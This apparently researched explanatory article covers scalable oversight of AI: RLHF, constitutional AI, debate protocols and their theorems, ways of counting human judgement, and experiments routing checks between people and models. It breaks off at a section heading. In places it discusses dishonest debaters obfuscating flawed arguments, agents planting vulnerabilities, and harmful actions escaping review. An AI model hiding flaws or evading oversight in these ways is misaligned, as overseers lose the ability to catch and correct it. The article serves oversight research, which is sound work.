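# How much evaluative judgement human overseers supply in scalable oversight of AI

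## Where human judgement enters AI oversight

Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot check in full. Its methods usually use other AI systems: one model may point out errors in another's answer, score it by written criteria, or argue against it in front of a judge. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 2016 definition that focuses on how to make effective use of a limited amount of human oversight in training. All the methods leave some of the judging to people. An overseer is anyone who does part of it, from a contractor paid to compare answers to a programmer who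 stops a coding tool halfway through a job. It is hard to tell from a method's name how much judging remains for them, and of what kind.

### Why people cannot check everything

The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) says that human judgement is limited in practice by the cost of people's time and the difficulty of the work they would have to judge. The cost matters even when each judgement is easy. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error against a numerical score, called the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues observed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that such training can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to score in full.

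Another obstacle is that some tasks are too difficult for one person to evaluate. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the examples of economic policy and the security of a large computer network, where no single person can understand enough of the situation to say whether an AI system is acting well. Someone could judge an economic policy by measuring growth several years later, but a system learns very slowly from such delayed feedback.

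In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike said that AI systems take on harder tasks as they improve, while the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate stays the same. His example is a model that writes an entire code base. People miss subtle bugs, but they can confirm a bug much more easily once a second model has pointed to the line. Leike expects evaluation to be easier than generation in most fields, though he acknowledged exceptions in cryptography.

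### The main schemes

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of a system's behaviour instead of scoring them. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a game and asked which was better, a judgement called a preference comparison. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It assigns each clip a total reward R, and the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)). The system then learns to maximise the reward this model predicts, while people continue to compare new clips. Developers of language models use the same method with pairs of written answers.

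In AI feedback, a model replaces the human labeller, often guided by written principles. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the company Anthropic, uses about ten principles in plain language. A model drafts a response to a harmful request, criticises the draft against a randomly drawn principle and rewrites it. The rewrites serve as training data. The improved model then produces pairs of responses, a model picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle, and those picks are used to train the reward model. Humans still supply the labels for helpfulness, so a model replaces them only in labelling harmlessness.

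In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which side is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, illustrate it with a choice of holiday. One system, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing to add, by which point the judge has followed only one of many possible lines of argument. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter. Models can also act as judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also tests weaker models in that role, and a model that stands in for the human judge in an experiment is called a proxy judge.

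Other schemes split a task into parts that people can check. In iterated amplification (Christiano et al., 2018), a person breaks a hard question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model trains on the results and can then help with harder questions. The person is necessary because the only standard for a good answer is implicit in how they combine the pieces. The paper's five toy experiments used a hand-coded algorithm in place of the person, so they provide no evidence that people can split up real tasks. In recursive reward modelling, a closely related scheme, assistants that people can already evaluate help them evaluate the next, harder task. Leike considers knowing when to trust the assistant a core open problem.

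These schemes require different kinds of judgement from the overseer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) observes that debate makes a person judge competing explanations, whereas recursive reward modelling passes part of the judgement to learned evaluators. It considers it premature to rank the methods for production agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as running code. Developers use preference comparisons widely, but Bodkin and colleagues find no documented case of a leading lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. Their remark fits debate and amplification better than RLHF or AI feedback.

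### Interpreting and evaluating

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) uses a case like this. A user feels tired and has trouble concentrating, and a rater must say which of two answers is more "helpful". One answer urges an immediate visit to a doctor and mentions depression, diabetes and a brain tumour. The other advises the user to relax and get enough sleep. The rater may care about accuracy, referral to experts and sparing the user anxiety.

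Before choosing, the rater has to decide what "helpful" means for this user. This takes interpretive judgement, which is deciding what a task, rule or criterion means in a particular case. Evaluative judgement is deciding whether an output is good, correct or acceptable, or which of two outputs is better. Two raters can agree on every medical fact in both answers and still choose differently because one prioritises accuracy and the other reassurance. The dataset records each rater's choice but not the reason for it.

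Written principles reduce the interpretation raters have to do but do not eliminate it. Buyl and colleagues sort cases into consensus, where all the relevant principles favour the same answer; conflict, where at least two favour different answers; and indifference, where none is decisive. In cases of conflict or indifference, the principles cannot determine the label, so the rater has to. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, says the rater reads the query in its context, relates it to the principles, decides which takes priority if they clash, and only then picks an answer. Plain cases hardly need the middle steps. For example, a rater can reject an answer that recommends a lethal dose without considering what "helpful" means.

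A model that does the labelling also takes over the work of interpreting the rules. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* that a model given the rule "minimize harm" may count only physical harm, or emotional and reputational harm too, and may switch between these readings unpredictably. They also gave GPT-4 control of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids harm to humans, and described a lockdown during a deadly epidemic. GPT-4 kept the doors shut with a couple inside. When told later that some time had passed, it let them out under the same laws, on the grounds that holding them longer risked more harm than good.

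### Six points at which people judge

Human judgement can enter an oversight scheme well before anyone labels an output, and well after.

1. People write the rules. Bai and colleagues chose their principles, by their own account, in a fairly ad hoc way for research purposes. In a later Anthropic exercise that He and colleagues describe, about 1,000 US adults submitted over 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes on them.
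2. People label examples. The contractors in the 2017 RLHF experiments did so after reading a task description of one or two sentences.
3. Someone settles disputes, whether between raters or between rules. Razeghi notes that this can happen in tie-breaking rules and aggregation procedures, and that nobody can recover such decisions from the final labels alone.
4. People validate the automatic grader, by comparing its scores with their own.
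5. Users intervene during a task. An intervention is a correction, an answer to the system's question, or an interruption.
6. Someone selects which results to keep: the code to merge, the experiment to report, the model to release.

The human judgement used to validate automatic scoring is easy to overlook because the scoring is promoted as automatic. HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, grades answers against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped build the benchmark, GPT-4.1 does the scoring, and OpenAI checked that scoring against doctors' own. GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another.

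Other medical benchmarks have adopted that standard. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, compares a group of 90 physicians with a group of 45 on 82,500 matched rubric decisions and uses their agreement as the reference point for its grader. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, tested nine candidate graders, all of which scored more strictly than the physicians' reference labels. The main grader's scores per case differed from these labels by 0.13 to 0.15 on average, compared with a gap of 0.235 between two physicians. Someone still had to decide that this was close enough, and that agreement with physicians who disagree among themselves was the right target.

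A person can be present at one of the six points and exercise little judgement there. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes that companies report an agent's oversight burden alongside its reliability, warns that mandatory human review gives false assurance when the reviewers cannot perform the check. Bodkin and colleagues go further and call approval without comprehension meaningless. That seems too strong, since a manager who accepts code because its tests pass has at least judged the tests adequate. But this involves much less judgement than reading the code, and an approval log would record both in the same way.

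### Units of measurement

Researchers and companies count human involvement in several units, and each has a blind spot.

| Unit | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Items that a person marked | Time and care spent on each |
| Bits | Information in people's choices; a two-way choice carries at most one bit | How much of the system's behaviour each bit governs |
| Hours | Human working time | What people decided in that time |
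| Judgement queries | Occasions on which a scheme consults its judge | The difficulty of each occasion |
| Interventions | Corrections, answers and interruptions during a task | Silent reading, and judgement before or after the task |
| Share of decisions | The fraction of decisions that a person made | Which decisions mattered |

Different measures of human judgement can give conflicting results, as an invented example shows. A team wants to rank 6,000 pairs of medical answers. If raters compare every pair at 30 seconds each, they supply 6,000 labels in 50 hours. Alternatively, three physicians spend ten hours each agreeing on a rubric, a model grades all the pairs, and the physicians check 400 of its grades at six minutes each. Human labels then fall from 6,000 to 400, and the share of pairs judged by a person falls from 100% to under 7%, but human time rises from 50 to 70 hours. The label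 count omits the 30 hours the physicians spent interpreting what a good answer is. Counting bits is also unreliable, because the result depends on how the rubric is encoded. The 400 checks carry at most 400 bits, but a 300-word rubric adds some 14,000 bits as plain text and far fewer when compressed, so the total could be higher or lower than for the original 6,000 labels.

Researchers make similar trades in real experiments. Christiano and colleagues (2017) asked people about short clips, whereas earlier researchers had asked about whole runs, and this let them collect roughly a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human time. The same work can also be described as feedback on under 1% of the system's interactions, as three to five seconds per query, or as half an hour to five hours of human time in all. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*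 (2025) deals with tasks that exceed any one expert's knowledge. It combines scarce ordinary labels with abundant complementary ones, which only rule an answer out, so people can supply more labels with less judgement required for each.

The number of bits can also understate human influence. Bai and colleagues remark that their ten or so principles contain very little information and deserve careful study for that reason. A few words in a principle can affect every label that a model produces under it, while a rater's single choice affects one comparison among thousands.

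### Quality for a given amount of human time

Buck Shlegeris (2024), a co-author of the amplification paper, argued in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that discussions of the field focus too much on AI actions that no human could ever understand. He thinks the more central case is a system that performs a great many actions, any one of which people would eventually understand if they investigated it for long enough. People don't have time to investigate every action that thoroughly, so a developer has to decide how much human labour to spend on each one, which determines how subtle a problem the overseers can catch. A good technique improves the quality of oversight for a given amount of human time.

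If human reviewers have a thousand hours to check a million AI actions, they can spend an average of 3.6 seconds on each. Contractors in 2017 needed about that long to compare two clips of a simulated robot, but it is far too little time to review a change to a large program.

Shlegeris adds a reason specific to AI risk. He expects much of the danger to come from early transformative models that are not far above human ability. It seems implausible to him that a harmful action by such a model would go undetected if the project spent its whole budget examining it, but very plausible that it would go undetected on the budget for a single action. He concedes that the distinction between "too expensive" and "impossible" to detect stops mattering for arbitrarily subtle actions.

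One reader of the post asked what it could mean to understand a single action, such as one left turn in a maze. The reply gave the example of a coding agent that submits a change for review. The reviewer must know enough about the code base, the tests and the purpose of the change to rate it and to notice a planted vulnerability, but need not know what the best possible change would have been. So the reviewer's evaluative judgement depends on an interpretive judgement about what the change was for.

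Shlegeris raises the possibility, as a question for research, that large models will learn more from each label. Developers might then do best with far fewer labels at a much higher price each, and people would judge less often but more carefully. A falling label count would therefore not necessarily mean that people were supplying less judgement. He also distinguishes two ways in which oversight of adequate quality can still fall short. Overseers may produce too few labels for the money, or they may produce them too late, leaving agents idle until a review is done.

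Reports from 2026 fit Shlegeris's emphasis. Bodkin and colleagues cite statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and argue that volume threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI output exceeds expert understanding. Their evidence includes testimony, such as an OpenAI researcher's remark that he barely looks at raw code anymore. This suggests that people have stopped reading the code, but leaves open whether they would understand it if they did. Shlegeris's argument depends on their being able to understand it, given time. In the paper he had co-written six years earlier, he and his co-authors doubted that any single person could understand tasks on the scale of economic policy.

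### Operational autonomy

Operational autonomy is how far a system runs without human decisions during a task, regardless of the human work that went into building it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* distinguishes five levels by the user's role while the agent works. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the orchestration code, the program that runs the agent, without giving the agent a task. Neither approach counts the people who wrote the agent's rules or labelled its training data. In the five-level scheme, the user can be another AI system, so an agent could apparently rank as closely supervised even if no person judged anything.

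Operational autonomy is a much weaker property than independence from all human input, and constitutional AI illustrates the difference. No person chooses between responses during its harmlessness labelling, so that stage is fully autonomous in operation. But people wrote the principles, crowdworkers wrote harmful requests for the model to answer, the process starts from a helpful model trained on human comparisons, and crowdworkers judged the finished assistant. People disagree about whether the word "autonomous" leads readers to forget this work.

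Anthropic reported that, as of August 2026, its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Bodkin and colleagues quote the scale behind that figure, in which an AI system leads when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the outputs. They point out that the person can do all three without understanding the work.

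## How few human judgements debate needs in theory

Computer scientists have proved that a judge needs to do very little in some theoretical models of debate. In one model, a judge can settle a dispute over a computation of about a million steps by reading 23 bits. The proofs replace the human judge with something simpler, either an efficient algorithm or a box that returns answers on request. How far the results apply to human judges depends on how closely these substitutes resemble them.

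### What a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate in 2018, replaced the judge with an algorithm, H, that reads statements and returns true or false. H must run in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. The two debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

The questions H can settle then depend on how many statements the debaters may make. Working alone, H can answer questions in the class P. If one system proposes an answer and H only has to check it, H can answer questions in NP, which includes puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. If a second system may reply, H can decide whether Alice has a move that no reply from Bob defeats. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers PSPACE, the class of all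 problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it would need exponential time.

Counting primes shows how little a judge may need to check. Suppose Alice and Bob debate how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰, a range of about 10³⁰ numbers. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, and the judge subtracts to get the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob names that half. They then repeat the process on that half. After 100 halvings a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. In total, the judge does about a hundred subtractions and one primality test.

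Irving and colleagues describe these arguments as "analogies only" and do not expect practical learning algorithms to solve everything in PSPACE. They conclude that, at least in theory, human feedback need not limit a system trained by debate. Their one experiment used an image classifier as the judge, which was given only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When two programs argued for different digits and took turns revealing pixels, it chose the honest program's digit in 88.9% of cases. That figure fell to 74.4% when the dishonest program did not have to commit to its false answer in advance.

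The PSPACE theorem proves that an honest winning strategy exists, but not that training would find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls the step from PSPACE to human supervision "tempting" and argues that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning.

### Human judgement as a black box

Nobody can write down the code for a person's opinion of a contract clause, so *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns yes or no without revealing how. The task becomes a computation that queries the oracle along the way. The paper also requires that the honest debater be able to win in polynomial time, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

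Debate uses two debaters because the computation can consult a black box. Without a black box, an efficient judge can check any PSPACE problem by questioning one powerful, untrusted system, as the theorem IP = PSPACE shows. With a black box, the theorem fails, but competition between two systems still lets the judge check the computation.

Brown-Cohen and his co-authors give the example of training a model to write legal contracts. Every passage has to be right, but paying an expert to read a whole contract for each training label costs far too much. In their protocol, one debater writes out every step of the argument that the contract is correct. The other points to a single step, and the judge consults a person about only that step. In the simplest version, where people always give the same answer to the same question, the number of consultations does not depend on the length of the contract.

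The theorem requires a written argument that people could check in full given enough time. It also requires the debaters to predict human judgement accurately on every question that arises, because they use those predictions wherever the judge would ask a real person. The authors concede that this may overestimate the models.

The computation must meet a further condition when people's answers vary. If the chance of a "yes" to any question shifts by at most one percentage point, the chance of a "yes" at the end of the computation must shift by less than K percentage points, for some number K. The number of consultations grows with K². Any computation of T steps meets the condition if K is about as large as T, but the protocol saves work only when K is well below √T.

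In the paper's example, a researcher asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The plan is to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, keep randomised trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks, and run the statistics. The first debater discards a study and states a probability of 3/4 that a person would call it clearly flawed. If the second debater objects, human raters judge the study. The first debater wins if the share who call it clearly flawed is close enough to 3/4.

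The number of human judgements can be constant and still be large. With K set to 1, the published protocol calls for nearly 20 million answers about the one disputed step, because the judge has to detect an error of 1/600 in the stated probability. A machine-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and a tighter analysis might greatly reduce the number. But any survey needs many ratings to be this precise. If people split evenly on a question, 90,000 independent ratings still leave a standard error of 1/600.

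### Counting the bits a judge reads

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how much of a debate the judge has to read. They define the Debate Query Complexity of a yes-or-no function f, DQC(f), as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to decide correctly. These bits can come from the input or the transcript, and the debate can be any length. The debaters again have unlimited computing power, and the model contains no black box. Everyone knows f and a circuit that computes it, which is a network of gates that each take two bits and output one.

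The main bound is DQC(f) ≤ log₂(size) + 3, where size is the number of gates in a circuit that computes f. The proof is a short protocol in which Alice argues that the circuit outputs 0 and Bob argues that it outputs 1.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate whose value, he claims, does not follow from its two inputs. If Alice wrote 1 for the output gate, he can simply name that gate.
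3. The judge reads the gate's number in Bob's message, which takes log₂(size) bits.
4. The judge reads three more bits: Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs.
5. If the value breaks the gate's rule, or if Bob has named the output gate and its value is 1, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

The honest side can always win. Suppose first that the true output is 0. Alice writes down the correct values, every gate follows its rule, and Bob loses whichever gate he names. Now suppose the true output is 1. Alice concedes if she writes 1 for the output gate, so she has to write 0, which means at least one of her values is wrong. Bob goes through the gates in order from the inputs to the output and stops at the first wrong value. The inputs to that gate are correct, so the wrong value breaks the gate's rule, and Bob wins by naming that gate.

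For a circuit with 2²⁰ (1,048,576) gates, Alice writes one bit per gate. Bob needs 20 bits to name a gate, and the judge reads those plus three more for the gate's two inputs and its output, 23 bits in all. If Bob names gate 700,001, an AND gate, and Alice's transcript gives it two inputs of 1 but an output of 0, Bob wins because the output should be 1. The judge uses 20 of the bits only to locate the gate and the other three for one elementary check. Doubling the size of the circuit would add one bit.

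The same trick works on the judge. In any debate with a polynomial-time judge, Alice can write out the judge's computation and Bob can point to one faulty step. A new judge then needs to read only O(log n) bits, where n is the length of the input. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors use this to prove that debates with such a judge can decide exactly the functions in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a fixed hint added for each input length. So any problem that debate can decide efficiently can also be decided by a debate whose judge reads only O(log n) bits.

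A judge cannot do much better than that. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each position based on the bits already read, can reach at most 2^ℓ different positions across all possible debates. If the answer depends on all n input bits, the judge must be able to reach each of them, so ℓ must be at least log₂ n. Letting the judge choose positions at random and err up to a third of the time lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

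According to the paper's conclusion, a million-bit input requires around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That number is the lower bound. The upper bound depends on the circuit that Alice has to write out, and is about 43 bits if the circuit has n² gates and 63 if it has n³, which is still very little to read.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Bob's search for the first wrong gate is easy only because nothing limits his computing power. When debaters have limited computing power, a dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts so hard that nobody can find the false part. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem, after it arose naturally in experiments.

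For example, suppose x is the product of two very large primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Both debaters can quickly test whether x is prime, so they know that one of her claims is false. Bob would have to factor x to identify the false claim, and no known method does that in a reasonable time. Alice divides each interval he challenges into smaller ones, and he will almost certainly end at a true claim.

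One answer, from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), is to have Bob estimate probabilities instead of locating the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice must then pick a subclaim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. She earns a reward only if she is right about the direction, and the reward is proportional to Bob's error. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates as the standard.

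Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice picks one, which is most likely true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, his error there is at most 0.01. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw neither of them can find.

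Because Bob is free to doubt everything, an honest Alice can lose a correct argument if small changes in the probabilities would change its conclusion. The protocol therefore guarantees her a win only when her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have a limited effect on the conclusion. A mathematical proof is not stable, because one false step invalidates it. The authors suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and debate the rest. They defend the stability requirement by arguing that people should distrust any argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements.

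An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three of the authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and corrected the error. The corrected theorem gives the debaters an incentive to answer correctly, but its guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still get a particular debate wrong.

### Ruling out fragile arguments

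Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, obtained a stronger guarantee for the same class of stable problems. Alice again splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can now either show that her argument is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case she loses at once, or pick a subclaim at random for further debate. At the end, a person judges the one subclaim that remains.

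In their example, the parties have agreed to accept a claim if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Say there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 meet this standard. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of choosing a false subclaim. If Alice had claimed only 50 papers, a single error could overturn the result and Bob might have to check all 50, so he would object that the argument is too sensitive.

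A number ρ, called fractional block sensitivity, measures this sensitivity. When ρ is 4, as it roughly is here, Bob can choose his odds so that he has at least a 1/4 chance of hitting a false subclaim. Over d levels of debate, the chance of catching a false claim in one run is at least 1/ρᵈ. The table shows the results if every claim at every level splits the same way as the first.

| Levels of debate | Subclaims at the bottom | Chance of catching a false claim in one run | Runs for a 95% chance |
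|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | at least 1/4 | 11 |
| 3 | 970,299 | at least 1/64 | 191 |
| 5 | about 9.5 billion | at least 1/1,024 | 3,067 |

The guarantee applies to each individual question, whereas the prover-estimator result holds on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy can depend on Alice's in complicated ways, so Li and colleagues expect training to be less stable.

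They also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better. To be right with probability 1 − ε, a checker must consult human judgement at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ times. With five levels (d = 5), ρ = 4 and a 10% error rate (ε = 0.1), that is at least 820 consultations, far more than the constant number in the 2023 paper.

The two results are compatible because they count different things. The lower bound treats Bob and the judge as one checker and counts every time either consults human judgement, even when Bob only predicts what people would say. Li and colleagues note that the 2023 protocol would need only one query to the human here, but the debaters' work would grow with the total number of subclaims, which is 9.5 billion at five levels. So a scheme can use very few human judgements if a model makes a great many predictions of them instead, but the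 result then depends more on how well the model has learned what people would say.

### From queries to human work

A judgement query can take very little work or a great deal. The judge in the circuit example reads 23 bits but consults its rule only once, on a question a child could answer. In the 99-paper example, one query is whether a published paper is correct, which might take a reviewer a day. The 2023 theorems account for some of this variation, since the judge's time grows with the length of the question, but they have no term for its difficulty.

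Debate may reduce a hard question to an easy one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) imagine two models arguing over a large change to a program. The dispute narrows to one function, then to one call to a software library, and finally to which version of the library is running, which a person can check quickly without understanding the rest of the code. Irving and colleagues give the example of a proof several thousand pages long in a field the judge has never studied. The debate ends at a single inference about "forgetful functors", which the judge must check as pure logic without knowing what the words mean. They expect this to leave readers uneasy and say that only experiments can show whether people are good at this kind of checking.

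The bounds are per debate, and training uses many debates. If a developer ran 100,000 debates with one five-minute consultation in each, people would spend over 8,300 hours judging. Irving and colleagues propose to train a model on human verdicts and let it judge most debates. They argue that this takes less data than training the debaters, because judging is easier than debating. After training, the 2023 scheme uses no human judgement. The system accepts the first debater's answer unless the second debater objects.

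All the debate theorems depend on how well the debaters play. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that no practical system will play optimally, and that they have no solid argument that nearly optimal debaters would be honest. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object to the assumptions that the two models are equally able and that one of them is truthful. They construct proofs that use only one system, for computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction ε of the human answers are wrong. The judge then needs on the order of 1/ε consultations. To make a task this robust, they suggest rephrasing the question or taking a majority vote among several people, both of which require people to answer more questions.

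Unreliable judges are a harder problem for the theory. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) contrasts debate theory's verifier, an efficient algorithm, with a person who may carry out a check incorrectly. Its guarantees therefore include a rate for such errors, which has to be supplied for each application. In the circuit protocol, misreading the disputed gate once can reverse the verdict. Repeating the judgement helps if the mistakes are independent, but people can share a bias. Irving and colleagues worry that judges may believe whatever they already wanted to believe, and suggest using several judges, selecting the better ones or training them. The 2025 paper leaves systematic errors in human input as an open problem, and experiments are needed to measure how accurate real judges are.

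Even with a perfect judge, someone has to put the question into a form that a debate can settle. *Debate is efficient with your time* starts from a function that everyone already knows, and lists human value judgements among the open problems. In the example of the 99 papers, people must first agree that a majority of correct papers is the right test, and on how sensitive an argument may be before it loses. The query counts do not include these interpretive judgements.

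The caffeine example also involves a judgement about how to measure learning. The researcher's plan uses final exam performance after at least six weeks, and a different measure might give a different answer. In one version in the 2023 paper, the model writes the plan itself and argues for each step. The debate then covers the plan as well, so if the second debater objects to the measure, a person has to decide whether exam results are a fair test of learning.

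## Experiments with human judges and AI assistance

Several research groups have measured how accurate human judges are and how much AI assistance helps them. In the most detailed study, a model checked 85% of a set of sentences for factual accuracy without human help, and people did better than the model on the rest. Showing them quotations from web pages made them more accurate, but showing them the model's reasoning and verdict misled them whenever the verdict was wrong. In two follow-ups on a wider range of tasks, combining human and model answers produced almost no gain.

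### Judges who could not read the text

Bowman and colleagues ran one of the first such experiments in 2022. People answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. The questions came from MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts. People with the assistant did better than either people or the assistant alone. The assistant supplied knowledge and read the texts, and the person decided which of its statements to believe.

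Two later studies tested debate on QuALITY: *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The human judges could not read the text, but the debaters could, and used evidence from it in their arguments. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which the judge hears a single adviser argue for one answer.

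Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too. They infer that debate helped partly by finding the relevant evidence, and less by helping judges check an answer. The usual comparison with consultancy is also tilted towards debate, because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) explain in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that the experiment therefore mostly confirms that hearing both sides is better than often hearing only the wrong one.

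An AI that finds evidence in a long text still saves people a lot of work. But a programmer reviewing a change usually has all the code and lacks the time or skill to judge it, and experiments that hide the text from judges provide little evidence about that situation.

### When to ask a person

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied a task in which nothing was hidden from the judges. They asked people to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini had written in reply to real users. Raters could search the web and chose from labels such as "accurate", "disputed" or "unsupported". The researchers counted "disputed" and "unsupported" as "inaccurate" and compared the resulting labels with the majority label of three specially trained raters.

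In the first wave, 475 people recruited online worked without AI assistance, and each completed about 25 ratings an hour. Individual ratings were correct 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority of the five or six ratings for each sentence raised this to 80.6%, although the figure in an appendix is 84.7%. A fact-checking model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro was correct 87.7% of the time.

The model was better overall but worse on the sentences it was unsure about. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. The model's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict. For example, if 18 of 30 usable runs end in "accurate", the verdict is "accurate" with a confidence of 0.6.

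The researchers then used a procedure called routing, which sent a sentence to people only if the model's confidence was 0.62 or lower. People judged 280 of the 1,918 sentences. The model was correct on 60.5% of those 280, and the human majority on 71.3%. Using human answers for those sentences and the model's answers for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%, significantly better than the model alone.

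Routing also reduces the human work. At the first wave's average pace and number of ratings, labelling all the sentences takes about 420 hours, and labelling only the 280 takes about 61. Those 61 hours produce about 30 more correct labels than the model does, or about one for every two hours of rating.

The 61 hours do not include the human work that went into the model. Skilled raters wrote demonstrations of all five steps for it to imitate and compared pairs of its outputs. A separate group of trained raters labelled every sentence, and the researchers needed those labels to know that the model's confidence was a reliable guide. They also chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the improvement, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new sentences.

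Routing has worked less well on other tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected 1,886 questions on specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and the detection of deception. More than 420 people took part, and three to five of them answered each question. In the main test, the human majority was correct 49.9% of the time and the model, GPT-5-mini, 68.9%. Routing raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, to 69.3%.

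People could have added more than that, because they were right on 8.9% of the questions where the model was wrong. But the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence could not be used to identify those questions.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a larger potential gain from combining human and model judgements, but no better way to achieve it. Their 3,957 items were closer to the work of overseeing AI, and some involved spotting a model's lies or an agent's unsafe plans. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people, with three people judging each item in each version of the experiment. Without assistance, the most common human answer was correct 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for a Sonnet model from Anthropic. Always knowing whether to trust the people or the model would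 have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than using the better of the two sources alone. Both follow-ups set their thresholds on separate questions, so they tested routing more strictly than Jain and colleagues did.

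Human judgement was still valuable on these tasks. People corrected the Sonnet model on about 500 of the 3,957 items (12.7%). They were also a better source of corrections than a second model would have been, because human and model errors overlapped less than Sonnet's and Gemini's errors did. The difficulty was finding those 500 items without asking people to judge every item.

### What to show the person

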